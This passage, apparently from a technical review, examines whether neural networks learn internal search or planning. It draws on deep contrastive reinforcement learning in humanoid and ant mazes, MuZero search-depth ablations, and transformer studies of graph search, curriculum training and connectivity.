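A reward is sparse if the agent receives it only for success, and shaped if it also rewards progress, such as getting closer to the goal. Each episode in these tasks lasts 1,000 time steps, and the agent scores one point for every step it spends near the goal and nothing for getting closer. An untrained humanoid almost never reaches the goal, so it would learn very little from this reward alone.

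Contrastive reinforcement learning avoids the problem by learning from the agent's own movements instead of the reward. Any place the agent reached later in an episode counts as a goal it has shown how to reach. A network called the critic turns a situation s and an action a into one list of numbers, φ(s, a), and a goal g into another, ψ(g). It then measures the distance between them:

d(s, a, g) = ‖φ(s, a) − ψ(g)‖

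In training, the critic has to pick out the goal that the agent really did reach from among goals taken from other episodes. The probability it gives to the right goal, g₁, is

e^(−d₁) / (e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₂) + e^(−d₃) + …)

If the right goal is at distance 1 and two wrong goals are at distances 3 and 4, this comes to 84%. Training raises the figure by moving the right pair closer together and the other pairs farther apart. A second network, the actor, learns to choose actions that the critic places close to the goal.

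When the agent acts, the actor runs once and outputs a movement. It doesn't simulate futures unless it has learned to do so within that forward pass. "Sparse reward" describes the task better than the training, because every episode supplies many examples of places the agent reached, even if it never finds the goal.

### What more layers changed

Wang and colleagues compared depths of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 layers on ten tasks, then tested even deeper networks on the humanoid mazes. They deepened the actor and the critic together, and added a shortcut around every four layers to make the deep networks easier to train. The table shows how many of 1,000 steps agents spent near the goal, on average, in seven of the tasks.

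| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm Push Easy | 308 | 762 |
| Ant U4-Maze | 11.4 | 286 |
| Ant Big Maze | 61 | 441 |
| Ant Hardest Maze | 215 | 387 |
| Humanoid (no maze) | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid U-Maze | 3.2 | 159 |
| Humanoid Big Maze | 0.06 | 59 |

Performance often jumped at a "critical depth" instead of rising steadily, at 8 layers in Ant Big Maze and 64 in Humanoid U-Maze. With four layers, the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the goal, and with 16 it walked upright. In the U-shaped maze, a 64-layer agent struggled to get round the wall and collapsed, while a 256-layer agent vaulted over it. Performance in this maze kept improving up to 1,024 layers, although the researchers limited the actor to 512 layers because its training became unstable. Training with 1,024 layers took 134 hours, compared with about three hours for four layers.

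The thresholds are less precise than they sound. Each depth tested was double the one before, so a jump seen at 64 layers could have come anywhere above 32. The score also stays near zero until the agent can reach the goal, which can make gradual improvement look sudden. The thresholds also depend on how the layers connect. *ANCRe* (2026) reports that on four of the same tasks, including Humanoid and Ant Big Maze, a 16-layer network with rearranged connections could match or beat a standard network four times as deep. At least on those tasks, then, the standard network did not need all 64 layers to carry out a long chain of search steps.

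Extra layers helped more than extra width. On three tasks, agents with eight layers of width 256 beat agents with four layers of any width up to 2,048. This is cleaner evidence for depth than the Sokoban comparison between DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,1), where the deeper network was also larger. Here the wide networks were much larger, because the number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the width but only in proportion to depth. Four layers of width 2,048 have about 35 million parameters, while 32 layers of width 256 have about 2 million. (The paper's text swaps how parameters grow with width and depth, but its figures are correct on this point.)

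A deeper agent might do better because it explores more widely or because it learns more from the same experience. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues trained three networks at once: a collector that moved through the environment, and a deep and a shallow learner that trained only on the collector's experience. With a deep collector, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one in all three environments tested. With a shallow collector, both learners did badly. So depth helps an agent learn from good experience, but it can't compensate for a lack of it.

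The gains also depend on the training method. SAC and TD3, two standard algorithms that learn to estimate future reward, did not improve with more than four layers. When contrastive agents learned from fixed datasets instead of exploring, going from 4 to 64 layers sharply reduced performance in two of three environments. If the extra layers gave agents a general ability to search, they might have helped there too, although the tasks were different.

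### Search or a better sense of distance

Much of the improvement probably came from better body control rather than better route choice. The score rose about fiftyfold on the plain Humanoid task, which has no maze. Vaulting over a wall also takes body control, and it removes the need to find a route around the wall. Wang and colleagues note that depth helped most on the tasks with the largest inputs, and the humanoid's input has 268 numbers compared with the ant's 29.

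Two results look more like planning. In Ant U4-Maze, the agent has to start by moving away from the goal. The four-layer critic's values seemed to depend on straight-line distance to the goal, even with a wall in between. The 64-layer critic's values were highest at the goal, with a trail of high values along the inner edge of the route.

For the other result, Wang and colleagues trained agents in Ant U-Maze only on starts and goals at most 3 units apart, then tested them on goals up to 6 units away. Four-layer agents reached only the easiest test goal, 4 units away. Agents with 16 layers had moderate success, and those with 64 did best, sometimes reaching the farthest goal. Wang and colleagues call this "stitching" because the agent combines short journeys into a longer one.

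An accurate sense of distance could produce both results. In the small maze below, each digit is the number of steps from that square to G.

```
#######
#S9876#
#####5#
#G1234#
#######
```

An agent guided by straight-line distance would push against the wall below S. One that has learned the step counts during training can just keep moving to a lower number, because the counts already account for where later moves lead. These counts are easier to learn in the robot mazes because each maze has a fixed layout that the network can store in its parameters, whereas the networks in the last section had to solve a new maze each time.

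Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that such distances can also carry an agent from short journeys to long ones. Their argument needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality,

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

so that going through a waypoint w is never shorter than the direct distance. Suppose the agent always takes the action that most reduces this distance, and that it already acts optimally for every pair of places less than c apart. A goal up to 2c away has a waypoint about halfway along the best route, and the best action for reaching the waypoint is also a best action for reaching the goal. The agent therefore acts optimally up to 2c, and by the same argument up to 4c, 8c and beyond. It never has to work out where the waypoint is.

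Real networks satisfy these assumptions only roughly. In a simple navigation task, contrastive agents that used the same kind of distance measure as Wang and colleagues kept about half of their success rate each time the distance to the goal doubled. A network designed to satisfy the triangle inequality kept about 80%.

Better representations can also improve performance without extra layers. In *Three Steps at a Time*, Korniak, Dybek and colleagues (2026) gave the critic the agent's next three actions instead of one and kept the default network depth. Across 11 tasks from the same benchmark, success rates rose by an average of 93%, and the critic's representations measurably improved. Some of the gain may have come from the agents also committing to three actions at a time.

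To tell whether the actor searches or relies on a learned distance, researchers would need to look inside it, much as Bush and colleagues did with their Sokoban agent. They could use a maze with two routes to the goal and train probes on each layer to detect the locations along both routes. If the actor searches, the earlier layers should represent both routes, and the later layers should represent one more strongly. Weakening the representation of that route should then make the agent take the other. If the actor relies on a learned distance, the probes might detect the agent's position, the goal and the distance between them, but no alternative routes. Wang and colleagues report no such probes or edits, and no one appears to have published this test on their agents.

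A simpler test by Myers and colleagues checks whether giving the agent waypoints improves its performance. It would not distinguish an agent that searches well from one with accurate distances, because neither would gain anything from the waypoints.

The closest internal evidence comes from *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which studies a related algorithm in which the agent practises reaching a single goal. Changing the representation of one patch of a four-room maze to match the goal's drew the agent to the patch, and the agent often detoured through it even when it went on to reach the real goal. Giving a whole room the opposite of the goal's representation made the agent avoid the room and find another way. Agents placed closer to the goal partway through training headed for the nearest goal-like area,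 even when a shorter path led to the goal itself.

These edits show that similarity to the goal steers the agent, which fits the distance explanation. They do not rule out search, because an agent that compared routes by their similarity to the goal would respond the same way. But Bastankhah and colleagues reproduced the exploration with a table of learned vectors and no neural network, so the exploration does not require deep computation.

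### How much look-ahead pays off

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) took the opposite approach in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, starting with MuZero, an agent with a built-in planner, and cutting the planner back. MuZero learns a model of its environment and uses it to simulate a tree of possible futures. At the end of each simulated line of play, a network estimates the reward still to come. The search results guide the agent's actions and also serve as training targets for the network.

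The eight tasks were Sokoban, Go on a 9 × 9 board, three video games, including Pac-Man-like ones, and three robot control tasks. Hamrick and colleagues limited the search tree to a depth of 1, 2, 3 or 5 moves, or left it unlimited, while keeping the number of simulations the same. They then measured how well the trained network performed without search.

In most tasks the depth limit made little difference. Even in Sokoban and Go, a tree two moves deep gave reasonable results, though deeper trees helped. Deeper trees also helped in Ms. Pacman and in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up and balance a double pendulum. They hurt in Minipacman and had no detectable effect in the other three tasks. One of these three was making a humanoid stand up, so deep look-ahead does not necessarily help an agent control a complicated body.

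The number of simulations mattered much more than search depth. Running more simulations improved learning in every task, although too many made performance worse in many of them. Trying more options was therefore often more useful than following each one further.

Search also contributed more during training than afterwards. On a scale where an untrained agent scores 0 and full MuZero scores 100, the median score was 90 for agents that stopped searching after training and 47 for agents that never looked more than one step ahead, even in training. Some tasks were large exceptions. Without search at test time, the share of Go games won fell from 72% to 40%, and the Acrobot score dropped by about two thirds. In Sokoban, the solve rate fell from 97% to 85%.

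More search did not make up for a lack of variety in training either. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new mazes. Planning with a perfect simulator helped, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but these agents still did much worse than agents trained on the type of maze used in the test.

These experiments measure how much explicit look-ahead helps a network that has already learned a great deal. The network's estimate at the end of a two-move search can reflect consequences many moves away. The network might also plan internally. For Sokoban, Hamrick and colleagues used a residual convolutional network to read the board, and the later Sokoban studies found that networks of this type can represent plans. A small benefit from a deeper tree therefore shows only that the agent can get much of its foresight without one, not that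 the task needs little foresight.

A longer or harder task does not necessarily need deeper search. A maze may take hundreds of steps to cross, but if its layout never changes, the agent can learn which way to go from each place. Hamrick and colleagues concluded that many popular environments, perhaps even Sokoban, may not fully test an agent's ability to reason. A better test of learned search would use new puzzles in which the correct first move looks no better than the others, or even looks wrong, until the solver has looked a known number of steps ahead.

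### Changing only the reward

Wang and colleagues used sparse rewards throughout, so their results cannot show whether sparsity encourages planning. To find out, researchers would have to train the same network on the same tasks with different rewards and then test each version for an internal plan. No published study appears to have done both.

Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) carried out the first half carefully in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*. In one of their tasks, the agent has to find an invisible path across a grid. A step off the path sends it back, so it must remember what it has learned. They kept the task, networks and training settings fixed and changed only the reward. One type of memory network, RetNet, succeeded in 16% of attempts when rewarded only for reaching the end, and in 75% when also rewarded for progress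 along the path. When the extra rewards were just as frequent but were given for returning to familiar squares, it succeeded in only 7%.

Which behavior is rewarded can thus matter more than how often rewards are given. In another task, agents had to repeat ten symbols in reverse order. Two standard recurrent networks succeeded about 90% of the time, whether they received a small reward for each correct symbol or the same total reward at the end. This comparison changes little besides reward sparsity, but the task requires memory and doesn't involve choosing between routes. Malegaonkar and colleagues measured success but did not examine the networks' internal representations.

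They also proved a theorem titled "Dense rewards need no lookahead". It applies when the reward depends on everything the agent has to remember and already ranks the available actions correctly. An agent can then act optimally without search by taking whichever action has the highest immediate reward. A sparse reward does not make search necessary, though, because the agent may learn an estimate of future reward that ranks the actions just as well.

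Other comparisons also don't test for planning. *From Sparse to Dense* (2025) compared agents trained with sparse rewards, dense rewards and a switch between the two. The internal states of agents with only sparse rewards took longest to settle, but this measures learning speed rather than planning. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) varied the reward for language models that plan trips, from frequent partial credit to credit only for success, and measured how well they did the task.

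The Sokoban agents learned to form plans even though they earned partial rewards, which is indirect evidence that planning does not require rewarding only final success. The experiment that reduced the penalty for idling did not change how sparse the reward was.

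## Graph search with a controlled look-ahead

In a maze or a Sokoban level, the look-ahead depends on the layout the generator produces, but researchers can build a graph puzzle to have whatever look-ahead they choose. Abulhair Saparov and colleagues did this in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, the source of the Alice puzzle, to find out which training examples lead a small transformer to search and whether larger transformers learn to search more easily.

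### Defining the look-ahead

Underneath the sentences about Alice is a graph with numbered points:

```
8 → 3 → 6
8 → 4 → 1
2 → 3
```

The start is 8 and the goal is 6. The network receives the five arrows in random order, followed by the start and the goal, and has to output the next point on a path to the goal. The answer is 3. The network must produce it in one forward pass, without writing any intermediate steps.

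Let P be the path from the start to the goal, and let S₁, S₂ and so on be the paths that leave the start and otherwise share no points with P. If |P| is the number of arrows in P, the look-ahead is

L = min(|P|, maxᵢ |Sᵢ|)

Here P is 8 → 3 → 6 and the only rival path is 8 → 4 → 1. Both have two arrows, so L = min(2, 2) = 2. If the rival path were ten arrows longer, the look-ahead would still be 2, because a solver would still find the goal after two steps. Removing the arrow from 4 to 1 would reduce the look-ahead to 1, because the rival path would then end after one step.

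Distance to the goal is a worse measure of difficulty than look-ahead, because in a chain without forks the first step is obvious however far away the goal is. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) restate the look-ahead as the number of rounds of breadth-first search needed to determine the first step. By this count, every chain without forks has a look-ahead of 1.

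### Three kinds of training graph

Saparov and colleagues compared three training distributions. For the "naive" graphs, a program lines up the points from left to right and gives each one up to four parents, picked at random from the points to its left. All arrows point to the right, so there are no loops. The program then shuffles the labels and picks a start and a goal at random.

Long look-aheads are rare in these graphs. A randomly chosen parent lies, on average, about halfway back to the left end of the line, so a path traced backwards from the 40th point might pass near the 20th, 10th and 5th and end soon afterwards. Long paths are therefore rare, and a long look-ahead requires two that leave the same start and stay apart. In a sample of 10 million graphs with 41 points, most puzzles had a look-ahead of 1 or 2, and almost none had one above 6. A network trained on such puzzles can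 get nearly all of them right by checking a few steps, so it gains very little from learning to look further.

Benchmarks can have the same weakness. Rameshkumar and colleagues calculated that the "hard" graphs in NLGraph, a test for language models, have an average look-ahead of at most about 1.8, although each has at least 26 points. OpenAI's o3-mini found a correct path in 99% of these graphs.

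In the "star" graphs, several chains of equal length lead from the start, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The number and length of the chains vary from puzzle to puzzle.

The "balanced" graphs take more work:

1. The program picks a look-ahead L, with every value equally likely. In a graph of 41 points the maximum is 20, because two chains of 20 arrows that share a start use up all the points.
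2. It draws a chain of L arrows from the start to the goal.
3. It attaches one or more rival chains to the start, each L or L + 1 arrows long.
4. It adds a chain that leads into the start. Otherwise the start would be the only point without an incoming arrow.
5. It uses any remaining points to add random arrows to and from the rest of the graph, favouring points that already have many. Otherwise nearly every point would have exactly one incoming arrow.
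6. It shuffles the labels.

The fourth and fifth steps remove regularities that a heuristic could exploit. Saparov and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on each kind of graph, and another on balanced graphs with look-aheads of at most 12. Training used 883 million examples per network. The table shows each network's accuracy on new puzzles. The numbered columns give the look-ahead of the balanced test graphs.

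| Training graphs | Naive | Star | 4 | 5 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 99% | 81% | 93% | 26% | 40% | 51% | 50% | 49% |
| Star | 65% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 96% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Balanced, up to 20 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Balanced, up to 12 | 99% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 67% | 49% |

The network trained on naive graphs probably guesses whenever the look-ahead exceeds 4. Its accuracy falls sharply between look-aheads of 4 and 5 and then rises, closely matching the accuracy of random guessing from 5 onwards. With a look-ahead of 5, a graph has room for up to seven rival chains, and picking a branch at random would be right about a quarter of the time. From 14 upwards there is room for only one rival, so guessing would be right half the time. Testing on naive graphs would not have revealed this weakness, because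 the network scores 99% on them.

Training on long look-aheads is not enough. The star-trained network handles long chains but solves only 65% of the naive graphs, probably because star graphs never contain points where paths join. The network trained on look-aheads up to 12 generalizes to 14 but declines to chance by 17. The results come from one network per training distribution, but the differences are large. Training on sentences like those about Alice gave similar results to training on numbered points.

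### Path merging

Saparov and colleagues proposed that the successful networks work on every point of the graph at once. For each point, the network stores a set of other points connected to it by a path, and each layer enlarges these sets by merging them. The table follows the set of point 8, at the end of a path 0 → 1 → 2 → … → 8, in a version where each point's set contains the points that lead to it.

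| Layer | Point 8 copies the set of | Its set afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 and 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 to 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 to 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 to 8 |

Copying from point 7 in the second layer adds point 6, because point 7's own set has grown. By the fourth layer, point 4's set goes back to 0. The distance covered can therefore double with each layer. If point 8 is the goal, its set eventually includes the right option at the start and none of the wrong ones, which identifies the answer.

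A network could also work forwards by storing the points that each point leads to. The network trained on look-aheads up to 20 mostly worked backwards. In 100 puzzles with a look-ahead of 9, points on the correct path tended to copy from one step back in the first two layers, two steps back in the third and four steps back in the fourth, as in the table. The network trained on look-aheads up to 12 worked mainly backwards in its first and fourth layers and forwards in its second and third. Saparov and colleagues suspect that the direction depends on the random seed.

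Path merging counts as search because it determines which options lead to the goal, which lets the network choose one that does. But a set does not record the order of its points, so the network can pick the right first step without representing a plan for the rest of the route.

### Testing the reconstruction

The evidence for path merging comes from the reconstruction method described earlier. To find the attention weights that matter, Saparov and colleagues tested each weight in two ways, first by setting it to zero and then by raising it to the largest value in its row. They needed the second test because some heads attended strongly to every position except one, and the small weight on that position carried the information.

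To find out what information an important weight depended on, they altered the input while holding the attention patterns of the earlier layers fixed, so that the change could not affect the weight through those patterns. They counted a copying step as explained only if earlier explained steps had brought the relevant information to both positions it connects. In the table above, for example, point 8 can copy from point 6 in the third layer because point 8's set already contains 6. They would count this step as explained only after tracing how information about 6 had reached point 8.

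In the network trained on look-aheads up to 20, the method found path merging in 92% to 99% of puzzles, depending on the look-ahead. In an untrained network, it found path merging in 5% of naive graphs and 5% of balanced graphs with a look-ahead of 1, and in none with a longer look-ahead.

The untrained network is an easy control, and the results for the naive-trained network are less reassuring. At a look-ahead of 5, the method counts 88% of puzzles as explained by path merging, although the network answers only 26% correctly. For the network trained up to a look-ahead of 12, it counts 84% as explained at a look-ahead of 19, where the network is guessing. The criterion requires information about every point on the correct path to reach the output, but a network might pass on this information without combining it correctly. Accuracy is therefore needed to tell whether the parts of the algorithm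 that the method finds work together.

The size of the merges partly explains the failures. Saparov and colleagues call a merge maximal if it joins the largest sets available at that layer. At a look-ahead of 5, 73% of merges were maximal in the network trained on look-aheads up to 20, compared with 23% in the naive-trained network. With smaller merges, the sets grow more slowly. The network trained on look-aheads up to 12 had more layers than it needed for 12 steps, so it could solve its training examples without maximal merges. Saparov and colleagues think this is why it fails on longer look-aheads that its six layers could handle in principle.

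### Larger graphs and larger networks

To test the effect of graph size, Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on balanced graphs with maximum sizes from about 10 to 50 points, using 14 random seeds for each size. They counted a network as having learned the task if its training accuracy reached 99.5% within 236 million examples. The share of networks that learned the task fell towards zero as the maximum graph size increased.

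They then fixed the maximum graph size at 31 points and compared networks with 0.9, 1.3, 6.0 and 60.4 million parameters, with four seeds each. All of them first reached a plateau, where their predictions had improved but they could not yet solve the task. Larger networks reached the plateau sooner, but size had no clear effect on how long they took to get past it. Networks with a design closer to that of current language models showed the same pattern. The main difficulty seems to be discovering the algorithm rather than having enough parameters to represent it. This fits the 2019 argument that learning part of a search algorithm may be no better than learning none of it.

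The paper's abstract concludes that increasing scale "will not lead to robust search abilities". The experiments are too narrow to support this:

- The largest network has 60 million parameters, while even small language models have hundreds of millions.
- With four seeds per size and large differences between seeds, a moderate benefit of size could go unnoticed.
- The comparison varied the networks' width, so it says little about adding layers.
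- The networks in the graph-size experiment had a limited number of examples. A six-layer network did learn to search graphs of 41 points when it had 883 million.

The paper's own conclusion is more cautious, allowing that much larger models might learn to search. It also suggests trying a curriculum, in which training moves from easy problems to hard ones, whereas the balanced distribution mixes short and long look-aheads from the start.

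Whether a larger network helps also depends on the graph. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) trained four-layer transformers on a single graph at a time. Each training example gave two points and whether a path led from the first to the second, but not the graph's arrows. The network had to infer the answer for other pairs. Larger networks did better when the graph was a grid whose arrows all pointed right or up, but the improvement was much smaller when the graph consisted of separate chains.

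In a grid, a network can assign coordinates to each point and tell whether one point leads to another by checking that neither coordinate decreases. For example, (2, 3) leads to (4, 3) but not to (4, 1), and the network can tell this without following any path. Separate chains have no such simple arrangement. Larger networks' better results on grids are therefore not evidence that they search better, since they can compare coordinates instead of searching, much as a network could use a learned distance in the robot mazes.

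### Writing down the steps

A network that writes intermediate steps can spread a search over several forward passes. Saparov and colleagues tested two versions of this approach. In the first, the network carries out depth-first search, which follows one branch until it ends and then returns to an earlier fork. The input contains the graph and the points visited so far, and the network predicts the next point. Three-layer networks learned the task at every graph size tested, up to 47 points, but learning became harder as the graphs grew. Larger networks needed fewer examples but used more computation overall, because each example took more computation to process.

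Training data again made a large difference. When the next correct step was to go back past 15 visited points, a network with standard training was right 15% of the time. Inserting blanks at random positions in the list of visited points during training raised this to 87%.

The second version, selection-inference, splits each step in two. The network first selects a visited point that still has an unvisited neighbour, then names that neighbour. On large graphs, the networks did well at selecting the point but badly at naming the neighbour, and adding parameters did not help.

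Reasoning models, which write long chains of thought, make a similar mistake. Rameshkumar and colleagues tested several language models from 2024 and 2025 and found that the accuracy of reasoning models dropped sharply at look-aheads of around 100 to 200, and at smaller look-aheads when the start had more branches. They read 20 responses in which DeepSeek's R1 wrongly concluded that no path existed, and in 15 of them R1 had overlooked an arrow in the input. The models also failed on long chains without forks, which require no search, but were almost perfect when the arrows were listed in the order of travel. Much of their difficulty was therefore in finding the next arrow in a long, shuffled list.

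The limits on depth-first search do not come from the transformer design itself. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* proves that two layers can carry out the full procedure with a width roughly proportional to the number of points, while a single layer would need to be much wider. It also proves that training on suitably chosen examples can lead a two-layer transformer to a depth-first search that works on new graphs. This proof applies to a simplified training process, so it doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will succeed.

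### Training in stages

Saparov's group tested the missing curriculum almost two years later, in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (Huang, Nickell and colleagues, 2026). They trained existing language models to name the next step of a proof in a single forward pass. At each stage, they varied the look-ahead between 1 and a maximum, which they raised when accuracy over the latest 800 examples reached 98%. The number of invented words in the proofs grew with the maximum.

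Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million parameters, reached 98% accuracy when training raised the look-ahead in steps of 8 to a maximum of 256. Without these stages, the same model stayed at about 45% with the same amount of computation. Training stalled with larger steps, at a look-ahead of 192 with steps of 32 and at 128 with steps of 64. Up to a maximum look-ahead of 128, the model also succeeded without stages, using 1.25 to 2.3 times as much computation. A curriculum is therefore not the only reason for the improvement since 2024.

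Huang and colleagues also compared models of different sizes and starting points, raising the maximum look-ahead one step at a time. They fitted a curve to each model's progress to estimate the look-ahead at which it would level off.

| Model | Starting point | Highest stage completed | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Pretrained | 9 | None fitted |
| Pythia-410M | Pretrained | 46 | 51 |
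| Pythia-1.4B | Pretrained | 75 | 82 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Pretrained | 133 | 235 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Pretrained | 244 | 324 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Random | 61 | 120 |

The Pythia models differ mainly in size, so they are the best evidence that scale helps. After equal amounts of computation, the four sizes had reached look-aheads of 9, 44, 58 and 94. But the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B reached a longer look-ahead than any of them, and it did considerably worse when it started from random parameters, so earlier training on ordinary text evidently matters as well as size. Even from a random start, Qwen3-0.6B completed a look-ahead of 61, three times the maximum in the original experiments, though on different graphs and with far more computation.

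Theory also supports training in stages. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses an agent that explores trees step by step, training first on trees of depth one and then, once it succeeds often enough, on trees of depth two. Under simplifying assumptions, this is enough for the agent to learn a depth-first search that also works on deeper trees. It learns part of the procedure in the first stage, so it only has to learn the rest in the second. Guez and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why Sokoban agents did better with more levels.

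The estimated ceilings are less certain than the progress. Pythia-2.8B had covered little more than half the distance to its estimated ceiling, and a curve with no ceiling predicted the length of its later stages equally well. Each model also trained with only one random seed, although the original study had found large differences between seeds. Because every stage includes easier problems, a model could reach 98% accuracy while guessing between two branches on the hardest 4% of problems. At stage 244, that 4% would cover the ten longest look-aheads.

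At each stage, the problems with the longest look-ahead are star graphs with two arms, meaning two chains that share a start. In the original experiments, the network trained on star graphs solved nearly all long chains but only 65% of naive graphs. Huang and colleagues measured accuracy but did not reconstruct the algorithm, so their models may have learned path merging or a procedure that works only on separate chains. Testing the models on balanced graphs, where paths also join, would help show which they learned.

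## Graphs within and beyond the reach of a network's layers

With path merging, each extra layer roughly doubles the distance a network can cover, so a network with few layers cannot solve every graph in one forward pass. Its training data may therefore include graphs it cannot solve. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that too many such graphs lead a network to learn a shortcut, which fails even on graphs that the network has enough layers to solve.

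The task is simpler than search. The links between points have no direction, and the network has to determine whether any path joins each pair of points, without ever choosing a move. But a network that searches a graph needs the same kind of information to identify which moves lead to the goal.

Ye and colleagues began by training two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 points, where each possible link had an 8% chance of being present. On new graphs of this kind, the transformers almost always got every pair right. They then tested the transformers on graphs made of either two separate chains of ten points or two separate cliques of ten points, where all the points in a clique link to each other. The transformers got almost none of these graphs completely right. Neither different training settings nor extra layers solved the problem.

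### How far L layers can reach

To find the cause, Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified "disentangled" transformer that contains only attention layers. An ordinary transformer adds each layer's output to the numbers it already holds, while the disentangled version stores the output next to them. This makes the computation easier to trace but doubles the amount of stored information with every layer.

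The input is the graph's adjacency matrix A, a table with a 1 wherever two points are linked and a 1 for each point paired with itself. The network starts with h = [I, A], where I is the identity matrix. Each layer then extends h to

[h, ReLU(h W hᵀ) h / n]

where W contains the layer's trainable weights, n is the number of points and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Powers of A record distances, because an entry of Aᵐ is positive exactly when the two points are at most m steps apart. If h contains Aᵐ and W is the identity matrix, the new part of h contains

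(Aᵐ × Aᵐ) × Aᵐ = A³ᵐ

so each layer triples the distance covered. The table follows the first point of a long chain 0 – 1 – 2 – 3 and so on. At the start, its set of known connected points contains only itself and point 1.

| Layer | Point 0 copies the set of | Point in both sets | Its set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 to 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 0 to 9 |
| 3 | 18 | 9 | 0 to 27 |

In path merging, a point copies from another point already in its set, so the distance only doubles. Here it can copy from any point whose set overlaps its own. This works because the links run both ways. In a directed graph, two points can lead to the same third point without either leading to the other.

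The diameter of a graph is the largest number of steps on the shortest route between any two connected points. A disentangled transformer with L layers can solve every graph with a diameter of up to 3ᴸ, which is nine for two layers and 27 for three. Ye and colleagues also proved that if the weights are non-negative and the graphs are large enough (23 points are enough for two layers and 65 for three), every such network gets at least one graph of diameter 3ᴸ + 1 wrong. In their proof, if the network ever links two unconnected points, it will repeat the mistake in a graph that also contains a long chain. If it never does, information cannot travel far enough to connect the two ends of the chain.

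A graph of two ten-point chains has a diameter of nine, so two layers can represent a correct solution, at least in the simplified design. The depth limit therefore does not explain the failure in the first experiment.

### Powers of the matrix or degree counting

Renumbering the points of a graph does not change which of them are connected. Ye and colleagues proved that if every layer respects this symmetry and the weights are non-negative, W must consist of blocks of the form aI + bJ, where J has a 1 in every position. In the first layer, the score for points i and j then includes

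a (A²)ᵢⱼ + b dᵢdⱼ

where dᵢ is the degree of point i, the number of links it has, counting the one to itself. The first term is positive only if the points are at most two steps apart, and later layers build it up into higher powers of A. The second term ignores paths and is large whenever both points have many links.

Degree counting is a good heuristic on random graphs, because points with many links usually belong to the same large connected group. It is useless on the two cliques, because every point has degree 10, so dᵢdⱼ is 100 whether or not two points belong to the same clique.

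Training tends to produce a mixture of the two solutions. Ye and colleagues trained a one-layer network on eight-point graphs without constraining its weights to the form aI + bJ, but the weights approached that form anyway. Both parts grew during roughly the first 200 of 10,000 training steps. After that, the share of the degree-counting part declined.

The training rule for b shows what drives this. Let q be the probability that the network currently gives to a pair being connected, and let D be the amount by which a larger b would raise the pair's score. Training reduces b when

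(sum of D over unconnected pairs) > (sum of D × (1 − q)/q over connected pairs)

and increases it when the inequality is reversed. The left side is the cost of linking points that have no path between them. The right side is the benefit of raising scores that are still too low. A connected pair with q = 0.9 has a weight of only 0.11 on the right side, while one with q = 0.01 has a weight of 99. Powers of A add nothing to the score of a pair that is more than 3ᴸ steps apart, so q stays close to zero for such pairs unless degree counting raises it.

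A connected graph beyond the network's limit has no unconnected pairs, so it always pushes the network towards degree counting. A disconnected graph within the limit pushes the network away from degree counting once its predictions for the connected pairs are confident. Which solution training finds depends on the balance between these two kinds of graph.

The theorem behind this account assumes non-negative weights that already have the form aI + bJ, and it averages over all random graphs instead of a finite sample. It also assumes that the inequality above holds at the point where training settles. Because q depends on the network itself, the theorem cannot predict what share of large graphs is too high.

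### Choosing graphs that the network can solve

Experiments support the limit of 3ᴸ even without the restriction to non-negative weights. Ye and colleagues trained a two-layer disentangled transformer on random graphs of 24 points (an appendix gives 20) and a three-layer one on graphs of 64 points. Training used a billion graphs for each network, a tiny fraction of the possible ones, since even 20 points allow more than 10⁵⁷. The two-layer network was at least 99% accurate for pairs up to nine steps apart, and the three-layer network for pairs up to 27 steps apart. Both became unreliable beyond those distances. A standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of nine steps.

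The analysis suggests removing graphs beyond the network's limit from training. When Ye and colleagues did this for the one-layer network, whose limit is three, the algorithmic part rose to nearly 100% of the weights, measured by their squared size. Even with a few graphs beyond the limit in training, the network still solved the two-chain test graphs perfectly as long as the algorithmic part made up more than about 90% of the weights.

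Training graphs can also be too easy. When their maximum diameter was two, the one-layer network handled the shorter test chains but failed on the longer ones. It did best with a maximum of three, which is the network's limit, and struggled on both shorter and longer chains with a maximum of four. The network that Saparov and colleagues trained on look-aheads of up to 12 may have failed on longer ones because its training graphs were too easy.

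The need for examples at the limit may also explain why extra layers did not help in the first experiment. A path through 20 points has at most 19 steps, so no training graph could have reached the three-layer limit of 27.

The remedy also worked for standard transformers. Ye and colleagues repeated the first experiment with the same two-layer transformer, but trained it only on graphs with a diameter of at most nine. It now generalised to the two chains and did better on the two cliques. This is good evidence that the choice of training graphs matters. It is weaker evidence about why, because removing graphs by diameter can also change how densely linked the remaining graphs are, and the researchers measured the algorithmic and degree-counting parts only in the simplified design.

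### Graphs that a network has to remember

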